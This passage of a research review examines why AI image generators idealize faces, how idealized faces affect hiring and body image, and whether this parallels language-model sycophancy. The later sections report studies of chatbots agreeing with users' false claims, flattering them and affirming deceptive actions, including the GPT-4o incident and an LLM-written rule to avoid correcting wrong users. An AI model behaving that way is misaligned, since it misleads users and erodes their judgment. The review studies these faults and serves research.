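Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced whose tastes these were. They pieced together the predictor's history from public code, data and an unlisted YouTube video that they found through an old message on LAION's Discord server. The training ratings came from three collections:

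| Collection | Images | Median ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530, mostly photographs | 201 | Members of an English-language photography contest site, 2002–2012 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 generated images | 1 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 web images | 1 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings in the second collection. According to its documentation, participants mostly came from rich Western countries, and their taste would lean toward "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric." In the photography contests, members rated how well a picture suited a theme, and pictures on themes such as fear tended to score lower. The predictor was trained on each picture's average score without its theme, so it may have learned to mark down grim pictures in general.

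Schuhmann also relied on his own taste to choose among several designs. He picked a simple one because he thought its top-ranked images looked best, although some of the others predicted the ratings slightly more accurately.

None of these people were rating faces specifically. If the predictor favors attractive people, it probably learned this from portraits that were appealing for several reasons at once, including the lighting, the composition and the person in them.

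### Whose pictures pass

To see whose pictures the predictor favors, Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of images that scored at least 6.5 with those in the whole collection, which starts at 4.5. For each word, they calculated its pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log(share of high-scoring captions with the word ÷ share of all captions with the word)

A positive PMI means the word is more common among the high-scoring images. "Woman" or "women" had the highest PMI of the identity terms tested and appeared in 15,706 high-scoring captions. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people tended to have negative values. "Latino" and its variants appeared in only 26 high-scoring captions. Their PMI was −0.95, so they appeared between 39% and 52% as often as expected, depending on the base of the logarithm.

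Captions mentioning Asian or African people were more likely to pass than those mentioning Europeans. The difference may not reflect a preference between the groups, because people seldom mention race when captioning a picture of a white person. The word "white" also had a PMI of −0.95, but it often describes objects, such as a dress or a wall.

The preference for women fits Mannering and colleagues' editing test, in which the predictor favored features such as earrings and gave lower scores to mustaches. *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes Krea, a company that develops image generators, which similarly found the predictor "highly biased towards depicting women, blurry backgrounds, overly soft textures." A preference for soft textures could favor smooth skin.

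More pictures of women in the training set would make generated women more attractive only if the predictor favored the more attractive women among them. The caption audit didn't test this, because it didn't measure attractiveness.

### How much a cut-off can change

The effect of a cut-off depends on how strict it is and how closely the score follows attractiveness. If both follow bell curves, then:

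rise in average attractiveness = r × φ(z) ÷ p

Here r is the correlation between the score and attractiveness, p is the share of images kept, z is the cut-off in standard deviations above the average score, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point. The rise is also in standard deviations.

Nobody appears to have measured r for this predictor on ordinary photographs of people. In Mannering and colleagues' test, the fifth-strongest correlation was −0.31 and "attractive" was not among the top five, so 0.3 is a generous guess for r. The table combines this guess with Schuhmann's image counts, starting from 2.37 billion images with English captions. The last column is for two hypothetical, equally common groups of people whose average scores differ by 0.3 standard deviations.

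| Cut-off | Images kept | Share kept | Rise in attractiveness | Share from the higher-scoring group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 million | 25% | 0.38 | 59% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% | 0.87 | 71% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% | 1.12 | 76% |

A small difference in average score can therefore produce a very uneven collection when the cut-off is strict. Taylor and colleagues audited the strictest cut-off, which other researchers often use for fine-tuning. Stable Diffusion 1.5 used a much looser cut-off of 5, so its training set was probably less skewed than their results suggest.

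A rise of 0.38 is only about a quarter of Stable Diffusion 1.5's gap on SCUT. Even if the score followed attractiveness perfectly, keeping the top quarter would raise the average by 1.26, which is still less than 1.57. (This assumes that pictures of people pass at the same rate as other pictures. In the small sample that Taylor and colleagues inspected by eye, people were more common in the middle of the range than at the bottom, so pictures of people may pass more often, which would make the rise smaller.)

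Much of the rest may come from the web itself. In the collection that starts at 4.5, 25 websites, mostly online shops, stock photo agencies and web hosts, supply about 36% of the images. Shops and stock agencies often hire models, so the people in their pictures were probably better-looking than average before anyone calculated a score. The photographs in Alvero and colleagues' comparison came mostly from Flickr, where more of the people are ordinary.

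Developers can use such filters more sparingly. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe using aesthetic scores only to remove extremely poor images, because deliberate blur can lower an image's score even when it is not a fault. They also removed AI-generated pictures from the first stage of training after finding that even a small proportion biased the results. Some developers do train on synthetic pictures, which could spread idealized faces from one generator to the next. The 27-generator audit did not include Krea 2, so it is unknown whether its faces are less idealized.

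### A generator with no filter and no reward

StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020, allows a simpler test because its developers trained it on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs from Flickr, without captions, an aesthetic score or preference tuning. Alvero and colleagues compared 211 StyleGAN2 faces with 45,676 of the FFHQ photographs and with faces from the 27 newer generators.

| Comparison | SCUT predictor (d) | MEBeauty predictor (d) |
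|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 above FFHQ photographs | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Newer generators above StyleGAN2 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Newer generators above FFHQ photographs | 1.25 | 0.87 |

StyleGAN2's faces scored higher for attractiveness on these two predictors than the photographs it was trained on. With 211 faces, the margin of error is about 0.14 either way, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. This gap is between a third and a half of the gap between the newer generators' faces and the same photographs. The rest could come from anything that changed after 2020, including training data, aesthetic filters and preference tuning.

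The celebrity labels put the newer generators barely above FFHQ (0.09) and well below StyleGAN2 (−0.46). That contradicts the newer generators' lead over StyleGAN2, but it still implies that StyleGAN2's faces scored above its own training photographs. All three measures seem to agree on this last result, so it is the one that most needs explaining.

Alvero and colleagues treat this comparison cautiously because current generators weren't trained on FFHQ. The comparison can't show how much each cause contributes to idealization in a generator such as Midjourney.

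### Why average faces look attractive

One possible explanation comes from psychology. In *Attractive Faces Are Only Average*, Langlois and Roggman (1990) predicted that people would find a face attractive if it was close to the population average. They used a computer to blend photographs of students, and raters found the blends more attractive than the individual faces that went into them.

Blending also blurs a picture and hides blemishes, which could make a face more attractive regardless of its shape. Face Lab's *The ‘Averageness Hypothesis’ of attractiveness* describes a later method that first warps every face to the average shape, so that the blend stays sharp. People still tend to prefer the blends, though this method also smooths skin. In *What Is Average and What Is Not Average About Attractive Faces?*, Langlois and her colleagues argue that none of the alternative explanations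 accounts for their results.

*Averageness, Exaggeration, and Facial Attractiveness* used a caricature program to move faces toward the average or exaggerate their distinctive features. Faces became more attractive as they approached the average, and the caricatures were not attractive. Other researchers have found that some extreme features can be attractive too, so averageness probably doesn't fully explain beauty.

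A generator that favored typical faces could therefore beautify people without any reward for beauty. StyleGAN2's truncation setting does almost exactly this, moving each face partway toward the generator's average face to avoid malformed results. In text-to-image generators, raising the prompt weight tends to make pictures from the same prompt more alike. Stable Diffusion 1.5's developers left out the caption in 10% of training examples to make this weighting work better.

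This would also explain why an image editor could flatter a sitter by drifting toward its generator's usual face, which would be attractive because it was average.

The spread of the scores is evidence against the simplest version of this account. If generators pulled every face toward one average, the faces should vary less in attractiveness than real people do, but in the audit they varied more. Differences between the generators' averages explain part of this, but without them the variance is still roughly 1.2 times that of photographs on SCUT and 2.2 times on MEBeauty. Faces could still be close to an average that differs from prompt to prompt.

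*Locating attractiveness in the face space* found that average features make a face more attractive only when they are average for the person's own racial group. If a generator's average face is mostly white, pulling a Black face toward it should add little attractiveness. That would fit the smaller gains for Black faces across the 27 generators, but not the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where Black faces gained about as much as white ones.

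Researchers could test whether averageness makes generated faces more attractive by measuring how far each face is from the average of its own group, in both the training photographs and the generated pictures. If averageness is the cause, the generated faces should be closer to the average, and people should find them no more attractive than photographs that are equally close. Turning up truncation or the prompt weight should also make faces more attractive. To measure the effect of the aesthetic filter, researchers could train two identical generators, one on pictures chosen by aesthetic score and one on a random sample of the same size, and have people rate the faces from both.

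### What tuning adds

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, blame preference tuning for aesthetic bias and attribute demographic bias mainly to the earlier training data. The faces generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 and StyleGAN2 do not fit this division neatly. The 27-generator audit also includes SDXL and Playground 2.5, which Guo and colleagues treat as a base model and its heavily aesthetics-tuned relative. Human raters scored SDXL's faces 0.85 points above photographs and Playground's 1.48 points above. More than half of Playground's gap over photographs was therefore already present in the base model, although the two models may differ in more than tuning.

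Guo and colleagues mainly argue that tuning every generator to one general standard of beauty narrows what users can make, because the standard can override an explicit request. To test this, they had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions to specify qualities that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting, blur or negative emotion. They used several generators to make images from both versions of each caption, then tested whether reward models picked the image that better matched the rewritten caption.

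CLIP and another model without preference training, BLIP, agreed with the reference answers 91% and 97% of the time. PickScore managed 85%, ImageReward 76%, HPSv2.1 57% and HPSv3 only 38%, which is worse than guessing. Several of these reward models started from CLIP or BLIP, so a failure to understand the captions is an unlikely explanation. (The reference answers came from a large AI model, which agreed closely with human judges.)

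Tests of facial expressions gave similar results. Guo and colleagues generated pictures of happy people and edited them to make the same people angry, afraid or sad. When the caption described an angry person, HPSv3 scored the angry picture above the happy one only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP. A version of FLUX that other researchers had tuned partly on HPSv2.1's scores drew happy faces well but often failed to draw angry, fearful or sad ones.

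A pleasing default can be defended on the grounds that most people want a pleasing picture, and Guo and colleagues accept one as long as users can override it. They worry that a single score represents an imaginary average person, and that users whose requests keep failing will adapt their taste to the generator. They think HPSv3's training makes this worse because its developers used only pairs of pictures on which annotators agreed almost completely, which removed the evidence that tastes differ.

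Nano Banana and GPT-Image can reportedly produce both conventional beauty and deliberate ugliness. This control doesn't make their default faces any plainer, since human raters in the 27-generator audit found GPT Image 1.5's faces the most attractive.

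## What idealized faces do to the people who see them

People who have just looked at several idealized faces may judge the next real face more harshly. Alvero and colleagues tested this by having 570 American adults evaluate applicants for a customer success associate job.

### A hiring experiment

Participants first rated the same four applicants, which showed how strict each participant was. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups, and everyone rated 20 more applicants. Twelve of these were real people whose unaltered photographs appeared in every group. The other eight differed:

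- 189 participants saw unaltered photographs of eight real people.
- 191 saw the same eight people with smoother, brighter skin.
- 190 saw eight AI-generated faces.

The written qualifications in each position were the same for every group, and the profiles gave no names or locations. Participants rated each applicant's hireability and trustworthiness from 1 to 7 and decided whether to offer an interview. The table shows how the 12 real applicants did.

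| Outcome for the same 12 applicants | Unaltered group | Retouched group | AI group | AI compared with unaltered, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered an interview | 77.4% | 78.2% | 72.5% | 23% lower odds (p = .037) |
| Hireability | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.07 | −0.15 (p = .042) |
| Trustworthiness | 5.22 | 5.23 | 5.00 | −0.17 (p = .007) |

The real applicants lost about one interview in 20 because of the AI faces. The adjusted rating differences are slightly smaller than the raw ones, apparently because the AI group had been a little stricter with the first four applicants.

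The result for trustworthiness is the most secure. Testing three outcomes gives three chances of a fluke, so the researchers corrected for this. They also used one-sided tests because they had predicted the direction of the effects, and all three results were statistically significant. With two-sided tests and the same correction, the p-value would be about .02 for trustworthiness and .07 for the other two.

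The applicants with AI faces benefited slightly. They scored 0.16 points higher for hireability and 0.13 higher for trustworthiness than applicants with unaltered photographs in the same positions, though they did not get significantly more interviews. The hireability lead of the applicants in those eight positions over the other 12 was 0.16 points in the unaltered group and 0.47 in the AI group, and about half of the increase came from lower ratings for the 12 real people.

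### Attractiveness or artificiality

The researchers deliberately chose very attractive AI faces. Other raters had given them an average of 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness, and the eight real people 2.99. The 2.76-point gap is more than twice the average gap between generated faces and photographs in the 27-generator audit. If the effect shrank in proportion to the gap, ordinary generated faces would lower the interview rate by about two percentage points instead of five, but nobody has tested this.

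The retouched photographs had no such effect, but this doesn't show that retouching is harmless, because a stronger filter might have lowered ratings of the other applicants too. The researchers made the retouching only as strong as the "One-tap Enhance" tool, which barely raises an attractiveness predictor's score, and no human raters checked whether the retouching made the eight people more attractive.

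The AI faces also differed from the real ones in polish and demographic mix. The real set included two White, two Black and two East Asian people, while the AI set included two Indian and two Brazilian faces and only one Black face. To test whether AI itself mattered, the experiment would have needed a fourth group that saw equally attractive real people. Alvero and colleagues cite older experiments in which people rated others as less attractive after seeing very attractive people, so photographs of fashion models might have had the same effect.

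Suspicion is another possible explanation, though the trustworthiness ratings make it less likely. In a separate task, people identified these eight AI faces as AI-generated 79% of the time, and a participant who noticed fake photographs might have begun to distrust every applicant. But that distrust should have affected the applicants with AI faces first, and participants rated those applicants as more trustworthy.

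A simple contrast between one face and the next doesn't fit the results perfectly either. Real applicants did not fare significantly worse immediately after an AI face, and the effect did not clearly grow as participants saw more of them. However, participants always saw two of the eight varying profiles before any of the 12 real applicants, so an effect that was complete after two faces would not have shown up as growth. The estimate of growth was also imprecise. Hireability fell by an estimated 0.017 points with each additional AI face, which would add up to 0.10 points between the second face and the eighth. That is two thirds of the whole effect, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

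### Viewers' own body image

Warnings about AI-generated people usually concern how viewers will feel about themselves. In Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026), Katy Bruchmann, a psychologist who studies social comparison, says she expects virtual influencers to imitate the thinness of celebrities. Her comment and OpenAI's warning about DALL·E 3 and body dissatisfaction are reasonable predictions rather than measured effects.

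In *Filtering Trust* (2026), 296 women who regularly used social media rated 10 AI-generated Instagram pictures of female influencers. Their satisfaction with their bodies fell on two measures, whether or not the researchers had told them that AI had made the pictures. Their trust in technology fell more steeply when they had been told.

This is fairly good evidence that a label doesn't prevent whatever harm the pictures do, but weaker evidence that the pictures caused the fall, because both groups saw AI-generated influencers. Pictures of real influencers might have had the same effect, and answering questions about one's body twice in a short time might have too.

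### How a beauty filter changes other people's impressions

A flattering picture may benefit the sitter even if it harms other people. Gulati and colleagues measured this with their pictures of 462 people before and after applying a filter from a popular selfie app. Each of the 2,748 participants rated pictures of 10 different people, five of them filtered, without knowing about the filter.

The filter raised the typical attractiveness rating for 96% of the people and lowered it for none. The average rose from 3.57 to 5.01 on a seven-point scale, and people with low initial ratings gained the most. The filter also produced a halo effect, with average ratings rising by roughly three quarters of a point for happiness and sociability, half a point for intelligence and a third of a point for trustworthiness, based on the study's regression lines.

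These gains in trustworthiness are larger than those the AI-faced job applicants received, although the difference in attractiveness was smaller. Participants in the hiring experiment also had qualifications to read, which may have made them rely less on the face.

The filter did not significantly raise perceived intelligence or trustworthiness for the 79 people who already scored 5 or higher for attractiveness. Across all the pictures, an extra point of attractiveness was associated with 0.30 more points of perceived intelligence before filtering but only 0.12 after. Gulati and colleagues suggest that filters could weaken the halo effect. That would make judgments fairer only if everyone used a filter, since an unfiltered person would still compete with people whose ratings had gone up.

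Filters raised women's attractiveness ratings slightly more than men's, by 1.53 points against 1.34. Raters also considered men more intelligent than women, and by the study's estimates, filtering made that gap about 4.3 times as large among male raters and 2.6 times as large among female raters. In an article about the study for the Royal Society, Gulati and Oliver warn that filters exacerbate gender stereotypes because they widen this gap.

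The evidence for this widening gap is weaker than it sounds. The analysis compares men and women at equal levels of attractiveness, although women received higher attractiveness ratings. It also puts the original and filtered ratings on separately estimated scales, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable in size. In a simpler analysis of each picture's median rating, men's perceived intelligence rose somewhat more than women's, but the two did not differ significantly after filtering. The paper's statement that men saw women as less intelligent after filtering than before therefore needs a more direct test.

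Gulati and colleagues asked only about desirable traits, but a beautified picture can also make people think worse of the person in it. McGill University's *Posting digitally enhanced photos of yourself could have a social cost* (2025) describes an experiment in which 76 students rated pictures of 60 women, each edited to five degrees. As editing increased, students thought the women had more friends but would be worse friends and less enjoyable company. Attractiveness ratings peaked at moderate editing, and were about the same for the most and least edited pictures.

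The McGill researchers also labeled a random half of the pictures "edited", whether or not they had been. The label did not change attractiveness ratings, but it lowered ratings of friendship and company. An AI editor that beautifies someone's picture without asking could therefore make others less interested in befriending them, particularly if a platform labels the picture as edited.

### How sitters feel after seeing a slimmer version of themselves

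In *Digitally curated beauty*, Makenzie Schroeder and Elizabeth Behm-Morawitz tested whether an altered picture of oneself does more harm than an altered picture of somebody else. Soman, Mishra and Chakladar (2026), in *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, give the details of the design. The 187 participants were American social media users with an average age of 36, and 156 of them were women. The researchers randomly assigned them to three conditions:

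- 63 people used a face-slimming filter on their own image.
- 79 people watched a video of someone else using the filter.
- 45 people used a filter on their own image that changed only the color.

Participants then answered questions about their bodies and their attitudes to weight. Some questions measured "body dysmorphic" thoughts, such as the belief that having their ideal looks would make them much happier. Scores on these questions are not a diagnosis of body dysmorphic disorder.

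People who used a filter to slim their own faces compared themselves with the resulting picture more than people who watched a video of someone else using the filter compared themselves with that person. *Social self-comparison* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the filter users also had more dysmorphic thoughts, a stronger desire to lose weight and a stronger preference for the filtered image over their real appearance. *Beauty filtered selfies are more damaging than filtered photos of others* (Reynolds, 2025) reports that their negative attitudes to fat people were also 11% stronger. Watching someone else use the filter had some of the same effects, but they were weaker.

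The color filter is the most useful comparison because both filter groups had to look at themselves on a screen. Schroeder told Dolan that the slimming filter was relatively subtle, so it is a better guide to what an image editor might do than a filter that transforms the whole face.

However, the group sizes are suspiciously uneven. If each participant had an equal chance of joining each group, sizes this different would occur only about 1% of the time. Participants may have dropped out of some groups more than others, in which case the people remaining in each group might have differed from those in other groups before they saw any filter. The researchers also measured the effects right after the task, so the experiment can't show how long they last.

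Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz conclude that dysmorphic thoughts and comparison with the altered self help explain the other effects. This is plausible, but they randomly assigned only the filters, so a desire to lose weight might just as easily have led people to compare themselves with the slimmer picture.

Surveys have a similar problem with cause and effect. Soman and colleagues describe two surveys of 780 beauty-filter users in India. Heavier users tended to have a worse body image and more fear of being judged on their looks. The filters may have made people anxious, or anxious people may have used more filters. *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media* reports links in both directions over time between appearance anxiety and a group of behaviors that includes using beauty filters.

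Another survey in the review suggests that people's reasons for using filters matter. Among 536 users, those who used filters to look like their ideal selves accepted themselves less, while those who used them to look true to life or completely different accepted themselves more. This fits the idea that idealization, rather than filters in general, does the harm, though people who accept themselves may choose different filters.

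### Beautification that the sitter did not request

No published study appears to have tested whether people see themselves differently after a current image generator beautifies their portrait without being asked. The eight studies that Soman and colleagues reviewed cover beauty filters, live video filters, avatars made from body scans and cartoon-like avatars. None had an AI editor alter a participant's photograph while carrying out an unrelated request.

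The closest experiment with a recent generator is Guan (2026), *Generative AI-assisted self-visualization and self-concept clarity*. Some participants wrote a description of themselves, then spent a minute looking at the picture ChatGPT made from it. Others made a picture of someone unrelated to themselves or viewed a ready-made one. Afterward, the first group had a slightly clearer sense of who they were, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a small difference remained two to three days later.

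Guan's result doesn't show that flattering portraits are good for people. Participants didn't upload photographs of their faces, so the pictures weren't ordinary likenesses. The study mainly measured how clear and consistent people's beliefs about themselves were, not how they felt about their looks.

The beauty-filter experiment can't settle the question either, because people who apply a slimming filter know that the picture has changed. Someone who asks an image editor for a new background may not know that it has also changed their face. If they notice, they may compare themselves with the new face, as Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz's participants did, or be annoyed, as Mischa Anouk Smith's account suggests. If they don't notice, they may accept the picture as accurate, since people tend to mistake improved pictures of themselves for the original. That could be harmless or even pleasant,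 at least until they compare the picture with their reflection.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by having an editor change the background of each participant's selfie. Half would receive the edited picture as it came, and half would receive it with their original face pasted back in. The researchers would ask participants how satisfied they were with their looks, immediately and a few days later, and only then ask whether they had noticed any change to their faces.

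## Whether idealization is the same fault as sycophancy in language models

Someone who mistakes an idealized portrait for an accurate one is much like a novelist who believes a chatbot's praise for a weak chapter, because both have received an error they like. It is harder to say whether the two errors have the same cause, because researchers disagree about what makes chatbots sycophantic and even about which behaviors count as sycophancy.

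### How approval can teach a chatbot to agree

The usual explanation for sycophancy in chatbots is that people reward them for agreeing. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested this on 15,000 pairs of chatbot answers from a public collection of human preferences. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers then found which features predicted people's choices. No single feature changed the chance that people preferred an answer by more than about 6%, but matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the most predictive. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

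The researchers also tested the preference model behind Claude 2, which scores text much as a reward model scores images. They gave it 266 misconceptions, each stated by a user, with several possible replies. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it seems, because the researchers had picked the agreeing replies from thousands of attempts, while the bare corrections gave no reasons.

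The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began to withdraw on April 28. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blames too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Most tests before the release looked good, and the few users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. Because it had changed several things at once, its account can't show how much the ratings contributed.

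*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out when preference tuning should increase agreement. The answer depends on whether agreeing with the user and earning reward tend to go together in the answers that the model gives before tuning. For a small amount of tuning, with β again as the penalty for departing from the original model, this amounts to:

change in the share of agreeing answers ≈ p × (1 − p) × reward gap ÷ β

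Here p is the share of answers that agreed before tuning, and the reward gap is the average reward for those answers minus the average for the others. With p = 0.3, a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.5, tuning raises the share by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.04, to about 34%.

The toy model of portrait tuning follows the same rule. Average attractiveness rose by w × s² ÷ β, where w × s² is the covariance of attractiveness and reward, just as p × (1 − p) × reward gap is the covariance of agreement and reward. The proposed remedies are also similar, since the paper derives a penalty for agreement and Mannering and colleagues subtract points for attractiveness. Approval could therefore produce either fault in the same way, though the mathematics can't show that it did.

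Sycophantic text can do harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the users mentioned manipulation or deception, and that sycophancy made people trust the models more. Ye and colleagues cite other experiments in which sycophancy made people's attitudes more extreme, increased their overconfidence and worsened their performance on tasks. Sycophancy is hard for users to notice, since participants in an experiment described in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) rated sycophantic models as less biased.

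### Where in training sycophancy appears

In Ye and colleagues' survey, 88.7% of 106 researchers agreed with the usual explanation, that preference training is the primary cause. Two studies from late 2026 suggest that this explanation is at best incomplete.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The stages were pre-training on large amounts of text, supervised fine-tuning (in which the model learns to imitate example answers), preference tuning and, for two of the models, a final round of reinforcement learning. The researchers gave every copy three existing sycophancy tests. The table shows the three models' average score at each stage, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy.

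| What the test measures | Pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Siding with an opinion the user has stated | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In all nine, the fine-tuned copy already scored at least 92% as high as the model did after preference tuning.

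That last figure slightly understates the effect of preference tuning. A model with no tendency either way would score 50% on the opinion test, so the useful measure is how far a score lies above 50. Tülu 3 scored 84.8% after fine-tuning and 92.0% after preference tuning, which means the fine-tuned copy had 83% of the later excess over 50, not 92%. The overall pattern still holds, especially for self-image, where nearly all of the rise came before preference tuning.

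The researchers also looked for the cause in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that goes with agreeing, then measured how strongly each dataset produced it. Examples from fine-tuning and preference tuning produced it about equally, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from fine-tuning. (This is suggestive rather than conclusive, because a dataset can produce the pattern without teaching the behavior.)

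Meta's *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined the human choices directly. It graded answers from three preference collections, counting agreement as a fault only when the user's claim needed correction. It then compared how often people preferred the more agreeable answer in a pair with how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable |
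|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The Meta team calls this preference weak and notes that it is often strongest where agreeing is appropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap between the first and last columns was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. The preference evidently depends a great deal on who rates the answers and under what instructions. Mannering and colleagues suspect that image ratings do too.

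A weak preference can still have a large effect. Excluding ties, raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time. In the toy model of portrait tuning, a 57% preference moved the average face by more than half a standard deviation. The Meta study audited the choices but didn't train a model on them, so it can't rule out this kind of amplification.

It did find amplification from another source. Many developers now use a language model to grade answers during training. The team selected 20 values that seemed likely to favor sycophancy, such as supportiveness, and had a language model write grading rules for them. The rules for social harmony included "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." After 1,000 steps of training on rules like these, a small model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when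 the rules favored the opposite values. Rules for randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

The largest effect came after training, from placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question. This raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7.0 points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to who was asking. No study has yet shown an image editor doing this.

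The argument about images has developed similarly, since some generators idealized people without any preference tuning. In both fields, finding the fault before preference tuning doesn't rule out human approval as a cause, because approval can influence the training data first, as it did through Stable Diffusion 1.5's aesthetic filter. Likewise, large chatbots that had already been through preference tuning wrote much of the fine-tuning text that Yang and colleagues studied. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this influence.

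The evidence that tuning is to blame is stronger for images, since predicted attractiveness rose in both of Mannering and colleagues' tuning runs. But those runs optimized for a reward model's score with few other constraints, while Yang and colleagues tested models that developers had released. Nobody has published a comparable stage-by-stage test of an image generator, so the difference may come from the experiments rather than the two kinds of model.

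### Agreement, praise and self-image

To ask whether idealization is the same fault as sycophancy assumes that sycophancy is one fault. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested that assumption for agreement and praise. If c is the user's claim, y the model's answer and y* the correct answer, they define:

- **Genuine agreement:** y = c, and c = y*.
- **Sycophantic agreement:** y = c, but c ≠ y*.
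- **Sycophantic praise:** the model praises the user extravagantly, whether or not the answer is correct.

If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, a model that calls the user brilliant and answers 5 is sycophantic in two ways, because it flatters the user and agrees with the mistake. The researchers counted only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody had suggested an answer, so they wouldn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

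The researchers averaged the model's internal activity when a behavior was present, subtracted the average when it was absent, and added the difference to the model's activity while it was answering. This made the chosen behavior more common and hardly affected the others. The pattern for praise also had little in common with either kind of agreement at any depth in the network. The main tests used arithmetic and simple facts, which are much simpler than real conversations, but the separation also appeared in harder tests. A developer who stops a chatbot from repeating false claims may therefore not reduce its flattery. If two kinds of sycophancy in one language model are this separate, there is little reason to expect a model that draws faces to share a mechanism with either.

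A looser definition of sycophancy may still cover both. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ELEPHANT test, which Yang and colleagues used for self-image. The paper defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face," the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. This definition doesn't require a stated belief or a correct answer. The paper instead compares models with people. In response to 3,027 requests for personal advice, models offered emotional validation 76% of the time and people 22%. When Reddit users had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 42% of cases.

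Goffman's "face" is a metaphor, but the definition also fits literal faces fairly well. Many people believe they look slightly better than they do, and an improved portrait protects that belief. The test also suggests that a human retoucher given the same instruction is a sensible baseline for image editors. A retoucher asked to add a dog to a portrait would presumably do so without changing the person's face.

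Experts might not call an idealized portrait sycophantic. In a survey, Ye and colleagues asked experts to rate 24 behaviors of language models from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise of the user scored 1.74. Behavior directed at the user as a person but expressed only implicitly, through tone or by leaving out criticism, averaged 0.14, close to neutral. Implicit and explicit behavior concerning the user's opinions scored about the same.

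The survey didn't ask experts about pictures. A flattering portrait seems similar to the behaviors they rated near zero, because it is directed at a person and contains no words of praise, but whiter teeth are much easier to notice than a warm tone. Implicit flattery of a user's traits, the kind of sycophancy closest to a flattering portrait, is also the least studied. Only one of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed dealt with it, compared with 44 on giving in to a user's factual error.

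Work on AI models that read images doesn't address whether idealizing a portrait is sycophancy. *PENDULUM* (2025), a sycophancy test for such models, covers text that contradicts a picture to agree with the user, not changes to the picture itself. In one example, models correctly counted three soccer players, then changed the number to two when the prompt hinted at two.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* sets the strictest test, requiring a cue from the user that invites agreement, a response that moves toward the cue, and a resulting loss of independent judgment. The table applies these definitions to Mischa Anouk Smith's dalmatian picture.

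| Definition | What it requires | Does the dalmatian picture fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement (Vennemeyer and colleagues) | The user makes a false claim and the model repeats it | No, because nobody made a claim about her face |
| Sycophantic praise (Vennemeyer and colleagues) | Extravagant praise of the user | Only loosely, because the picture contains no words of praise |
| Social sycophancy (Cheng and colleagues) | Excessive protection of the user's self-image | Only if the user is the person in the picture |
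| Three conditions (*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*) | A cue, a shift toward it and a loss of judgment | No, because a request for a dog is no cue about cheekbones |

In Smith's case the user was her boyfriend, so even the broadest definition of sycophancy doesn't quite fit. It would fit better if Smith had uploaded the picture herself, but the editor might well have produced the same face.

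### The case for the parallel

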